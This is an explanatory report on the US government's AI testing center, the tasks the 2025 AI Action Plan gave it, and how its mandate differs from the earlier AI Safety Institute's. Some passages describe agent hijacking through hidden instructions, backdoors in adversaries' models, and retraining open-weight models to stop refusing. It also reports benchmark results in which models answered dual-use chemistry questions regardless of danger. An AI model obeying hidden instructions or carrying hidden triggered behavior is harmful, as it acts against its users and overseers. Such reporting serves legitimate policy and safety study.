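# The tasks of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation under the July 2025 AI Action Plan

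## What the center and the AI Action Plan are

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the United States government office that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and works with the companies that build them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The center was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026.

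Several of the center's current tasks come from "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", a strategy paper that the White House published on 23 July 2025. The plan recommends actions for federal agencies on each area of AI policy and assigns some of them to the center. It does not legally require the center to test models, and the center has no power to make companies hand them over for testing.

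### A standards agency with no power over companies

NIST is the government's measurement laboratory. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that works with NIST, lists the agency's fields as measurement science, standards and technology. Most of its work has little to do with AI. NIST staff keep official time, calibrate instruments, and sell materials of precisely known composition so that other laboratories can check their equipment. They also maintain the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of software security flaws.

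A standard, in this field, is a written specification of how to make, measure or check something, which others can adopt. NIST's best-known contribution on AI, the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, is of this kind. It sets out a procedure that organizations can follow to find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. Companies are not legally required to follow it. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) likewise describes NIST as developing voluntary standards, guidelines and best practices together with the people who will use them.

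A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a new drug off the market because Congress gave it that power by law. Congress made NIST responsible for research, measurement and standards, but it has passed no statute that lets NIST license an AI model, demand access to one, or fine a developer.

A NIST document can still become compulsory if a body with more authority requires its use. Federal law requires agencies to use NIST's cryptography standards on most of their systems, and the Defense Department writes NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information into its contracts with suppliers. No law yet requires companies to take the center's tests of AI models.

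According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told an awards ceremony on 27 May 2025 that companies want somewhere to go to have a model checked, and added, "we're not going to regulate it." The center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, making "voluntary agreements" with developers and outside testers.

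So the center has to be worth working with, and part of what it can offer is access to the rest of the government, since it coordinates with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and with the intelligence agencies. Max Fenkell, who handles government relations at the AI testing company Scale AI, gave a similar account of his firm's partnership with the center in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). He said the government side understood the risks and could bring people together, while Scale knew how to build good tests. Scale has an obvious interest in the partnership going well, but the division of labor he describes is plausible.

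The center is part of NIST, which also has a much older AI effort in its Information Technology Laboratory, one of the agency's main research divisions. The laboratory runs its own AI programs and maintains the Risk Management Framework, so a NIST publication about AI is not necessarily the center's work. When the center took the name CAISI, NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the center would stay within the agency and collaborate regularly with the laboratory. The center's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the center's acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

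### Three names for one office

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST. The Trump administration kept the office but dropped "safety" from its name, apparently at a late stage. On 29 May 2025 the news site Axios still expected the new name to include the word, in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June.

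The change to CAISSI has a different origin, and it began well outside NIST. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Under it, federal agencies are to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. (The White House unveiled a voluntary accord with AI companies on the same day, which Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, covered along with the order.)

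By 30 September 2026, one day after the order, NIST had retitled its general topic page on AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. The agency also posted a statement that it was updating its communications to include the new term, which Wiley read as the start of the switch across government. The center was renamed within a month of the order, since FedScoop was calling it "recently renamed" on 28 October. NIST seems to have published no separate reason for the change.

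Besides replacing "AI" with "SI", the renaming reordered the words and added "Advancing", so the first A in the abbreviation no longer stands for "AI". A straight substitution would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation".

The order's phrase "super intelligence" is misleading because AI developers and researchers use superintelligence (usually one word) to mean a hypothetical system that outperforms the best human minds at nearly everything. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set. When NIST staff write about "SI systems", they mean ordinary AI systems, and the center's new name did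 not expand its remit.

The order also requires the president's science adviser to draft a legal definition of super intelligence, so Congress may eventually see a proposal for different wording. The draft was due on 28 November 2026, according to a calculation in *The government stops saying AI* (2026) on the website Inside the Suits. Until Congress acts, the statutes continue to use the term "artificial intelligence".

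Readers of the center's publications will find both old and new terms. The order does not require agencies to rewrite documents they have already issued, so the Action Plan keeps its title and its references to CAISI. The center's web page has the new name at the top and, further down, a news item about a "CAISI Assessment". Newer documents, such as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), use the new terms throughout. "Uplift" in that title means how much better people do a task with an AI model than without one.

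### The vocabulary of model testing

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks, unlike systems built for one job, such as reading X-rays. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in March 2023, but three years later it no longer was, because newer models were more capable. An office that tests frontier models therefore has to keep testing new ones, since results for older models don't cover them.

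An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A tester might evaluate capability by giving a model a program with a known security hole and recording whether the model finds the hole and can write code to exploit it. To evaluate behavior, the tester might ask several models the same politically sensitive question and compare their answers. Either kind of evaluation can take minutes or months, and some include human volunteers who attempt a task with the model's help.

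A *benchmark*, the most standardized kind of evaluation, is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can use it to compare models. Scale AI built the DualChem benchmark with the center. Experts compiled its 600 chemistry questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level training checked them. Scale has tested about 30 frontier models on it.

Benchmarks can become less reliable once their questions circulate widely, because developers may end up training their next models on them. A model may then score well because the answers were in its training data. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale kept DualChem's data private for this reason. But outsiders have to take more of the result on trust when they cannot inspect the questions. Government testers face the same tradeoff as companies, and there is no simple way to avoid it.

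*Safeguards* are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests or block its answers. A chatbot asked for instructions to make a nerve agent should refuse, and if it starts to answer, a separate program that scans its output may cut the answer off. Requests that could be harmless are harder to handle. Chemists call a procedure "dual-use" if it can make both something useful and something dangerous, and DualChem consists of questions about such procedures. Scale found that models often recognized a question as potentially dual-use and answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, the company's research lead on the project, had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but the results showed no such pattern. Answering an ambiguous chemistry question isn't a failure in itself, since most people who ask have ordinary reasons. But if refusals are unrelated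 to the danger, the safeguards do little to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones.

The center needs to measure capability and safeguards separately, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still be able to give detailed information about them to anyone who gets past the refusal.

That matters most for an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds, also called weights) anyone can download and run on their own computers. Examples are GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the center evaluated in April 2026. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for abuse, fix a weakness or cut somebody off. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control at release, because anyone with a copy can keep it indefinitely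 and train it to stop refusing requests.

The center cannot compel developers to cooperate, so it can test a closed model before release only if the company agrees. If a model's weights are public, the center can download it and test it on government machines without asking the developer. Its lack of regulatory power is therefore less of a handicap with Chinese developers, several of which publish their weights, than with the American companies that keep theirs private.

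An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions with limited human input. If asked about flights to Denver, a chatbot gives advice, while an agent with access to a browser and a credit card can search airline sites, choose a flight and buy the ticket. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes agents as "capable of autonomous actions". Their mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's because a bad action may be complete before a person has seen it.

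### What kind of document the Action Plan is

The AI Action Plan originated in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which Trump signed on 23 January 2025. The order, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, gave the president's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser 180 days to "develop and submit to the President an action plan". The officials in those posts, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, signed the finished plan. Rubio, the secretary of state, was also filling the post of national security adviser at the time.

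The AI Action Plan is 23 pages long, according to a summary by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET noted that many of the recommendations echoed the more than 10,000 responses the government received when it asked the public for ideas. The White House's official summary page, *America's AI Action Plan*, calls the plan a "roadmap" and divides it into three pillars: accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The pillars contain 30 headings, on subjects ranging from electricity grids to forged evidence in court, and more than 90 recommended actions, many of them assigned to a lead agency.

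Testing AI models is a small part of the plan. The center's work falls mainly under a few headings in the innovation and diplomacy pillars, including "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" and one on evaluating the national-security risks of frontier models.

According to CSET's summary, the plan's key proposals are only recommendations, limited to the tools the federal government already has. Congress did not vote on the plan, so it creates no new powers or penalties. It also provides no money, because only Congress can appropriate funds. An executive order is stronger because the president can use it to direct agencies and set a deadline, as Executive Order 14179 did with its 180 days.

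Trump turned parts of the plan into three executive orders on the day it came out. They covered permits for data centers, exports of American AI technology, and ideological bias in AI systems the government buys. The export order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to set up a program. None of the orders dealt with testing models for national-security risks, so that part of the plan remained a recommendation with no deadline.

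The center was not free to ignore the plan. NIST answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president, and an agency head will normally treat a recommendation signed by three senior presidential advisers as an instruction. But the plan gives no way to decide which tasks come first when staff and money run short, or to tell when a task is overdue. The center also had to fit the plan's tasks in with the duties Lutnick had given it in the statement of 3 June, seven weeks before the plan appeared.

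## The tasks the center was given

The center's tasks come from two lists. Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025 gave it six broad functions, and seven weeks later the Action Plan gave it a longer set of specific jobs under eleven of the plan's thirty headings. The plan did not replace the June list. When NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it said the center and its earlier partners had renegotiated their terms to reflect both Lutnick's directives and the plan.

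### The sixteen actions in the plan

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the plan in a public database of AI laws and policies, has seventeen bullet points that name the center. They contain sixteen distinct tasks, because the recommendation to "build, maintain, and update as necessary" AI evaluations related to national security appears word for word under the headings on frontier models and biosecurity. But NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, gives the number of tasks as seventeen.

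In the order in which they appear, the sixteen are:

| Pillar | Task | The center's part |
|---|---|---|
| I. Innovation | Test Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points | Leads |
| I | Collect and pass on intelligence about foreign frontier AI projects | Shares, with the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and two White House offices |
| I | Start a research program on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them harder to attack | Supports; DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, leads |
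| I | Organize a hackathon in which American academics look for flaws in AI systems | Shares, with three departments and the National Science Foundation |
| I | Publish guidelines that help federal agencies evaluate AI systems themselves | Shares, with the rest of NIST |
| I | Hold meetings at least twice a year on how to build evaluations | Leads, as host |
| I | Help American AI developers protect their work from hackers, insiders and other threats | Shares the lead, with the Defense and Homeland Security departments and intelligence agencies |
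| II. Infrastructure | Write technical standards for high-security AI data centers | Shares the lead, with the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the rest of NIST |
| II | Set up a body through which operators of critical infrastructure share warnings about AI threats | Supports; Homeland Security leads |
| II | Publish a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies | Advises; the Director of National Intelligence leads |
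| II | Bring AI into the standards, practices and equipment of incident-response teams | Shares the lead, with the rest of NIST |
| II | Add AI to the federal playbooks for responding to cyber incidents | Advises; the playbooks belong to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| III. Diplomacy and security | Evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers | Leads |
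| III | Assess adversaries' AI systems for vulnerabilities, hidden behavior and foreign influence, and compare American and foreign AI | Leads |
| III | Recruit leading AI researchers into government | Shares, with other agencies that also need them |
| III | Build and maintain evaluations related to national security (printed twice) | Shares, with national-security agencies and research institutions |

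### Who answers for which task

The plan assigns these roles in a few stock phrases. Because the plan has no penalties, those phrases are the best clue to who is responsible if a task isn't done.

The plan has three actions "led by" the center alone, all of them about testing models. One is to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The center is to do this "in partnership with" the developers and with help from other agencies that have expertise in those weapons. Part of the drafters' reasoning was that, because America leads in AI, the risks in American models preview what foreign adversaries will soon have.

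The center also leads the assessment of adversaries' AI systems. It is supposed to check them for backdoors, meaning hidden behavior that a particular input sets off, and to look for "malign foreign influence" through their use in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the economy. The assessment also covers the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI, and "the state of international AI competition", which could be a large research task by itself.

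The plan also has the center test Chinese models for censorship and Chinese Communist Party talking points, though the Commerce Department formally leads this work "through" it. The plan allows some discretion here, because the center is to do research but publish evaluations only "as appropriate".

The plan places the meetings on evaluations "under the auspices of" the center, which makes it the host. This is a modest job, but "at least twice per year" is the only quantity or date in any of the sixteen actions, so this task is also the easiest for an outsider to check.

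Responsibility is less clear in the eight actions the center shares with other agencies. The plan has four agencies or groups of agencies leading the protection of AI developers, and it names no leader for the intelligence-gathering, the hackathon or the construction of new evaluations, which are to happen through "collaboration" or joint coordination. Sharing some of this work makes sense, because the Energy Department has many people who know how to build a nuclear weapon and the center has few. But the plan names no particular official for Congress to question if the evaluations are never built. Where the plan assigns work to "NIST at DOC, including CAISI" (DOC is the Commerce Department), NIST's leadership has to decide how to divide it between the center and the Information Technology Laboratory.

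Other agencies lead the remaining four actions. DARPA runs the research program, and Homeland Security sets up the warning network, an information sharing and analysis center. As the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes the idea, organizations such as banks and utilities would report AI-enabled attacks, and the network would alert the others so that they could patch their systems. The center is consulted on the intelligence agencies' assurance standard. It has a smaller role in the cyber playbooks, where agencies' security chiefs are to consult their AI officers and privacy officials as well as the center.

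The center controls model testing and a series of meetings, but for many of its other tasks it depends on larger agencies choosing to involve it.

The center's tasks are also not clearly separated from NIST's. In a March 2026 briefing for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) counted more than 25 actions that name the agency directly. Several do not mention the center, including one to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. Another is for NIST to measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. But the center lists such studies among its example projects on the December 2025 recruitment page, so the sixteen actions do not cover all of its work.

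### The six functions of June 2025

Lutnick's list is shorter and reads more like a job description. The Commerce Department published it as six bullet points, most of which closely resemble tasks in the Action Plan.

| Function in the June statement | Counterpart among the plan's actions |
|---|---|
| Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Partial: guidelines for agencies' own evaluations, data-center standards, incident response |
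| Make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security | Evaluating frontier models with their developers |
| Lead assessments of American and adversary capabilities, the adoption of foreign AI, and international competition | Second half of the action on adversaries' systems |
| Lead assessments of vulnerabilities and malign influence from adversaries' AI | First half of the action on adversaries' systems |
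| Coordinate with other agencies to develop evaluation methods and run evaluations | Building and maintaining national-security evaluations |
| Represent American interests abroad against burdensome regulation, and work for American dominance of international AI standards | None that names the center |

The center's page still lists all six functions under the CAISI name. NIST has changed "AI" to "SI" throughout and replaced two mentions of the Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff". The functions are otherwise the same.

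The plan's action on adversaries' systems is so close to the June wording that the drafters evidently started from it. The action on frontier models differs more. In June, the Commerce Department confined the center to "unclassified" evaluations and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The plan omits the word "unclassified", lists more weapons, and refers to "novel" risks that the most powerful systems may pose in the near future. A tester working from the June list could reasonably ignore a danger that nobody had yet demonstrated, but that would be harder to justify under the plan. Neither document explains the difference, so it is unclear whether the drafters meant to widen the mandate.

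The plan gives the center no role of its own in diplomacy. The State and Commerce departments lead the plan's action on countering Chinese influence in international bodies, and the action does not mention the center. The center can still take part as an office of Commerce, and the international function it was given in June remains in force.

More than half of the plan's tasks were not on Lutnick's June list, which had nothing on hackathons, regular meetings, warning networks, intelligence collection or protecting developers from theft. It did not include Chinese censorship either, unless "malign foreign influence" is read to cover it. Lutnick's statement did mention censorship, but in a domestic complaint that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of national security".

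The center's stated priorities have since shifted somewhat from both lists. NIST's March 2026 briefing gives five focus areas. The one listed first is to support the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy, which neither list explicitly assigns to the center. The other four are to shape the international environment in favor of American AI, track competition with China, support secure deployment, and protect American AI from adversaries.

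### Two things the plan left out

None of the plan's actions concerns standards for AI agents, but by March 2026 the center had done a good deal of work on agent hijacking, an attack in which instructions hidden in material an agent reads make it act against its user. In the briefing, NIST filed this work under the action on "the science of measuring and evaluating AI models", which names NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. The work fits that action only loosely and fits the June function on improving the security of AI systems much better. The center's later initiative on agent standards had a separate origin.

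The plan also asks for censorship tests of Chinese models only. Under the same heading, it addresses American models through procurement, directing the government to contract only with companies that keep their language models objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". The center has no role in checking this. NIST likewise described the center's work as measuring "foreign political bias" on a December 2025 page.

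The plan does not require the center to run the same tests on American models, though the center could do so, and without that comparison the results are harder to interpret. If a Chinese model avoids answering a quarter of the questions about Tiananmen Square, to take an invented figure, a reader will want to know how often American models avoid awkward questions too. Assessing American models is also difficult. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) that models often pick up political leanings from their training data without any decision by the developer, so an assessor would need a credible way to tell accidental slant from deliberate steering. The same difficulty applies to Chinese models, but China's official censorship rules make deliberate steering a much better guess there.

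### First reactions to the list

Policy researchers mostly welcomed the plan, partly because the center still existed. Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) called the center's 17 mentions in the plan exciting, given that its survival had been in doubt until about six weeks earlier. Withers of CNAS made the same point and hoped the plan would help the center recruit people and deal with companies more confidently.

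The testing of frontier models got the warmest reception. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock (2025) put it first. He also praised the emphasis on standards, the measures to develop the young science of evaluation, and the incident-response work, which he thought makes the country more resilient without directly burdening innovation. But he wanted the government to have the "personnel, expertise, and authorities" to guard against national-security risks, and the plan could not grant new authorities. He wrote that the plan's value would depend on how agencies and later executive orders carried it out.

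Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the plan's basic design in a statement collected by Tech Policy Press as more oversight of AI systems with "a hands-off approach to hard and fast regulations".

Oscar Delaney of IAPS observed that the plan provides for meaningful scrutiny of adversaries' AI but fairly little transparency from American developers, whose unreleased internal models may be ahead of anything abroad. This criticism is fair. The center is supposed to test American models in partnership with the companies, but the plan doesn't call for companies to tell the government what they are running internally, so the center may not know what to ask for. Delaney suggested legal protection for whistleblowers. Janet Egan of CNAS, commenting on the action to protect developers from theft and sabotage, thought mandatory security requirements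 might eventually be necessary.

Michael Depp of CNAS called the censorship tests of Chinese models "a great first step" and wanted the government to also support companies, nonprofits and hobbyists who release versions of those models with the censorship trained out. His colleague Vivek Chilukuri was more interested in the comparisons of foreign and American AI. He wrote that the intelligence agencies usually focus on foreign countries and the Commerce Department on the United States, and that their analyses are rarely combined. An office in Commerce that works with the intelligence agencies could help combine them, which is a better argument for including the center in the intelligence task than any the plan offers.

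The most common worry was the center's capacity. Cybersecurity Dive reported the day the plan was released that the center had struggled as NIST lost AI and cybersecurity researchers. Jenny Marron of IAPS asked what would push agencies to carry out the plan's security parts at a time of cuts, when none of the three accompanying executive orders covered them. Ee and O'Brien wanted Congress to write the center into law and fund it properly. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* lists the AI duties Congress has given the agency, which come from acts of 2020 and 2022. Those duties fall on NIST as a whole, so a future secretary could reorganize the center much as Lutnick did.

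Four months later, Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told ETO (2025), CSET's data project, that the office already had many priorities and might struggle to carry out everything the plan had assigned to it. Pay is one obstacle. According to *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the federal pay cap and senior researchers five times the cap or more. The federation was arguing for a new laboratory outside the civil service, but the pay gap would be a problem for the center too.

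In 2026 IFP estimated that the center would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all of the plan's tasks and Lutnick's functions, compared with the roughly $15 million it had. Estimates like this depend heavily on assumed staff numbers, and IFP wants the center to grow. Its sketch of a $26 million version is more useful because it shows which work would be cut first. That center could still run basic tests for weapons risks, cyber capabilities, backdoors and Chinese propaganda, and could hold the twice-yearly meetings. It would have to drop the DARPA program and the hackathon, and could do little on the warning network, incident response or the protection of developers. Nearly all the tasks that would be dropped or reduced are ones the plan has the center share with other agencies or do in support of them.

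## How the mandate differs from the AI Safety Institute's

Much of what Lutnick and the Action Plan asked of the center was already the job of the AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration built up the institute's mandate over a year, mainly in three documents. The last of them is close enough to Lutnick's statement to compare the two almost phrase by phrase.

### The institute's three documents

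President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. It covered AI policy broadly. Its opening paragraph listed the risks of fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation first, then lost jobs and weaker competition, and national security last. The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

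The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute two days after the October 2023 executive order on AI, to help with the order's assignments. According to the department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and would work with universities and civil society as well as companies. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also lists reducing algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy.

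Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released a strategic vision for the institute in May 2024. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists its two principles as "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "AI safety depends on science". The goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices, and support the institutions working on them. NIST's summary does not mention China or weapons, whereas the center has published reports on Chinese models.

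The third document, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, is much closer to the Action Plan. It made the institute the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing, before and after release. The institute had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to seek early tests of at least two frontier models. Testers were to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on their own, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. The institute also had to report its findings to the president every year, and other agencies had to send it their own test results within 30 days. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department were to handle classified testing for cyber and nuclear risks.

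So the institute had an explicit national-security mandate seven months before Lutnick gave the center one.

### The two mandates side by side

| | The institute, 2023–2025 | The center, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Advance the science of AI safety, on the view that beneficial AI depends on it | Help industry harness and secure commercial AI; evaluate and "enhance" American innovation |
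| Risks in scope | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting autonomously; where appropriate, also privacy, discrimination, bias and free expression | "Demonstrable" national-security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Relation to companies | Voluntary testing, while a separate rule made developers of the largest models report to the Commerce Department | Voluntary testing, with no reporting rule behind it |
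| Foreign governments | Work with allies' safety institutes on common methods | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology; secure American dominance of AI standards |
| Foreign models | No task | Check adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence; compare them with American ones; test Chinese models for censorship (added by the Action Plan) |

### What carried over

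The testing work stayed nearly the same. Biden's memorandum called for "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing", and Lutnick's June 2025 Commerce Department statement calls for "unclassified evaluations" under "voluntary agreements". The memorandum lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy as the risks to test for. The statement omits system autonomy but lists the other three in the same order, so it was probably based on the memorandum.

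The center also kept the institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST had announced in August 2024, on renegotiated terms. It kept the institute's consortium of more than 280 organizations too, although NIST removed "Safety" from the consortium's name in May 2026.

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. He left Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, in force until June 2026, when he replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). For a year, at least on paper, the center therefore had Lutnick's functions as well as Biden's. The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) criticized the old memorandum for burdening the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". NSPM-11 does not mention the Commerce Department, NIST or the center,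 so it removed the written basis for the center's main role in government testing.

### What dropped out

Lutnick's six functions for the center omit the societal harms that NSM-25 assigned to the institute. Under NSM-25, the institute's tests were also to address, where appropriate, risks to human rights, civil rights and civil liberties, including privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. The institute was to advise developers on the use of models to harass or impersonate people as well.

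It is less clear how much work stopped as a result, because the old institute seems to have done little of the work on societal harms that it was supposed to do. Oduro (2025), a critic of the new mandate, also thinks the old institute handled these harms badly, as she writes in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*. She works for the research organization Data & Society and attended the first workshop for the institute's consortium, in November 2023. NIST had proposed a working group on "Society and Technology". She asked for every group to address bias and discrimination, since they affect evaluation, red-teaming and synthetic content. That did not happen, and the Society and Technology group became "Safety & Security". The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2025), a nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, pointed out that the draft of the institute's main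 guidance for developers did not help them prevent improper bias in their models or avoid facilitating unlawful discrimination.

Work on synthetic content (images, video, audio and text that AI has generated or heavily altered) had produced more. NIST published its first guidance report on the subject on 20 November 2024 (NIST, 2025), and had opened a challenge to find ways to detect it. The same week, an international network of safety institutes announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, NIST reported from the network's first meeting.

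The reversal came within months, before the institute was renamed. In March 2025 NIST sent the consortium's members a new cooperation agreement. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, the agreement no longer mentioned tools for authenticating content, tracking its origin or labeling it as synthetic. NIST also dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". Lutnick's list also omits synthetic content. One of the consortium's 2026 task groups covers bias and misinformation, but it aims to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts.

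The mandate also dropped safety as a subject in its own right. In Lutnick's statement, the word appears only in the institute's old name. Testing whether a model can help build chemical weapons is safety work whatever the office calls it, so the change in wording matters less than the removal of system autonomy from the list of risks. Autonomy was the risk that other parts of the government were least likely to cover. Under NSM-25, the possibility that a model might carry out malicious acts by itself was a reason to test American models. Lutnick's list mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only under adversaries' systems, so the center has clear instructions to look for hidden behavior in Chinese models but not in American ones.

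CAISI still has some room to cover autonomy, because the June list of risks begins with "such as" and the Action Plan's phrase about "novel" risks could include it.

Another loss was the reporting rule in Executive Order 14110. The order used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, to make companies building the most powerful models tell the Commerce Department about them. Reports had to cover training plans, the physical and digital protection of the model's weights, and red-team test results. By October 2024 companies had begun to comply, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), and the department had proposed making the reports quarterly.

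The institute could not require tests either, but unlike the center, it belonged to a department that knew which large models were being developed. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 reintroduced some tasks similar to those in Biden's order, but the Congressional Research Service describes the new order's oversight as voluntary.

### What is new

The biggest addition to the mandate is the evaluation of foreign models, which the testing section of NSM-25 does not mention. The Biden administration addressed its concerns about foreign developers through American suppliers. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. NSM-25 also asked the president's economic advisers to assess how competitive American AI companies were. Lutnick assigned the assessment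 of international competition to the center and added the testing of adversaries' systems.

Timing probably explains part of this difference. DeepSeek released R1, which persuaded many Americans that Chinese developers were close behind, in January 2025, three months after the memorandum.

Evaluating models for censorship has a partial precedent in NSM-25, which listed freedom of expression among the rights that a model might endanger. The Action Plan's version is much narrower because it covers only Chinese models.

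The change in how the center is meant to deal with foreign governments is sharper. In 2023 the institute was to "align and coordinate" its work with its counterparts in allied countries. Lutnick's statement does not mention allies, and it describes foreign governments as the source of regulation that the center should resist. Oduro concluded that the center was interested in "capture" rather than collaboration. She also thought it naive to suppose that the old institute had no such ambitions, and NSM-25 supports her view, since its first objective was for the United States to lead the world's development of safe AI. But the institute led by agreeing on methods with other countries, and opposing their rules is a different job that needs different staff.

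### A new name or a new purpose?

Some observers expected little to change. Weeks after NSM-25 appeared, the law firm Covington (2024) suggested that AI policy might show some continuity under Trump, whose first administration had also issued AI orders. In late May 2025, Axios reported that a draft press release gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. After the announcement, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

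The Axios report is weak evidence, because the draft still had "Safety" in the office's title and the final text may have changed in other ways too. ARI had a reason to stress continuity, since the same statement asked lawmakers to give the center enough money and authority. But its reading fits three of Lutnick's six functions: writing guidelines, testing models under voluntary agreements, and coordinating with other agencies all have close precedents in Biden's order or memorandum. The other three, which concern adversaries' systems, international competition and foreign regulation, have no close precedents there.

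Lutnick described a much bigger break. Besides complaining about censorship and regulation, he promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." This is hard to believe as a description of the institute, which had published voluntary guidance and had no power to limit anyone. The only compulsory element was the reporting rule, which was not the institute's, and Trump had rescinded the order behind it four months earlier. Paulo Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, also noticed that Lutnick rejected national-security standards as a limit on innovators and then promised that the center would uphold them.

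Political signals before the renaming were also mixed. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Axios (2025) reported that the institute's staff had not been invited to the summit. But Fortune (2025) reported that Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists, and its AI work in particular, at his confirmation hearing a few weeks earlier.

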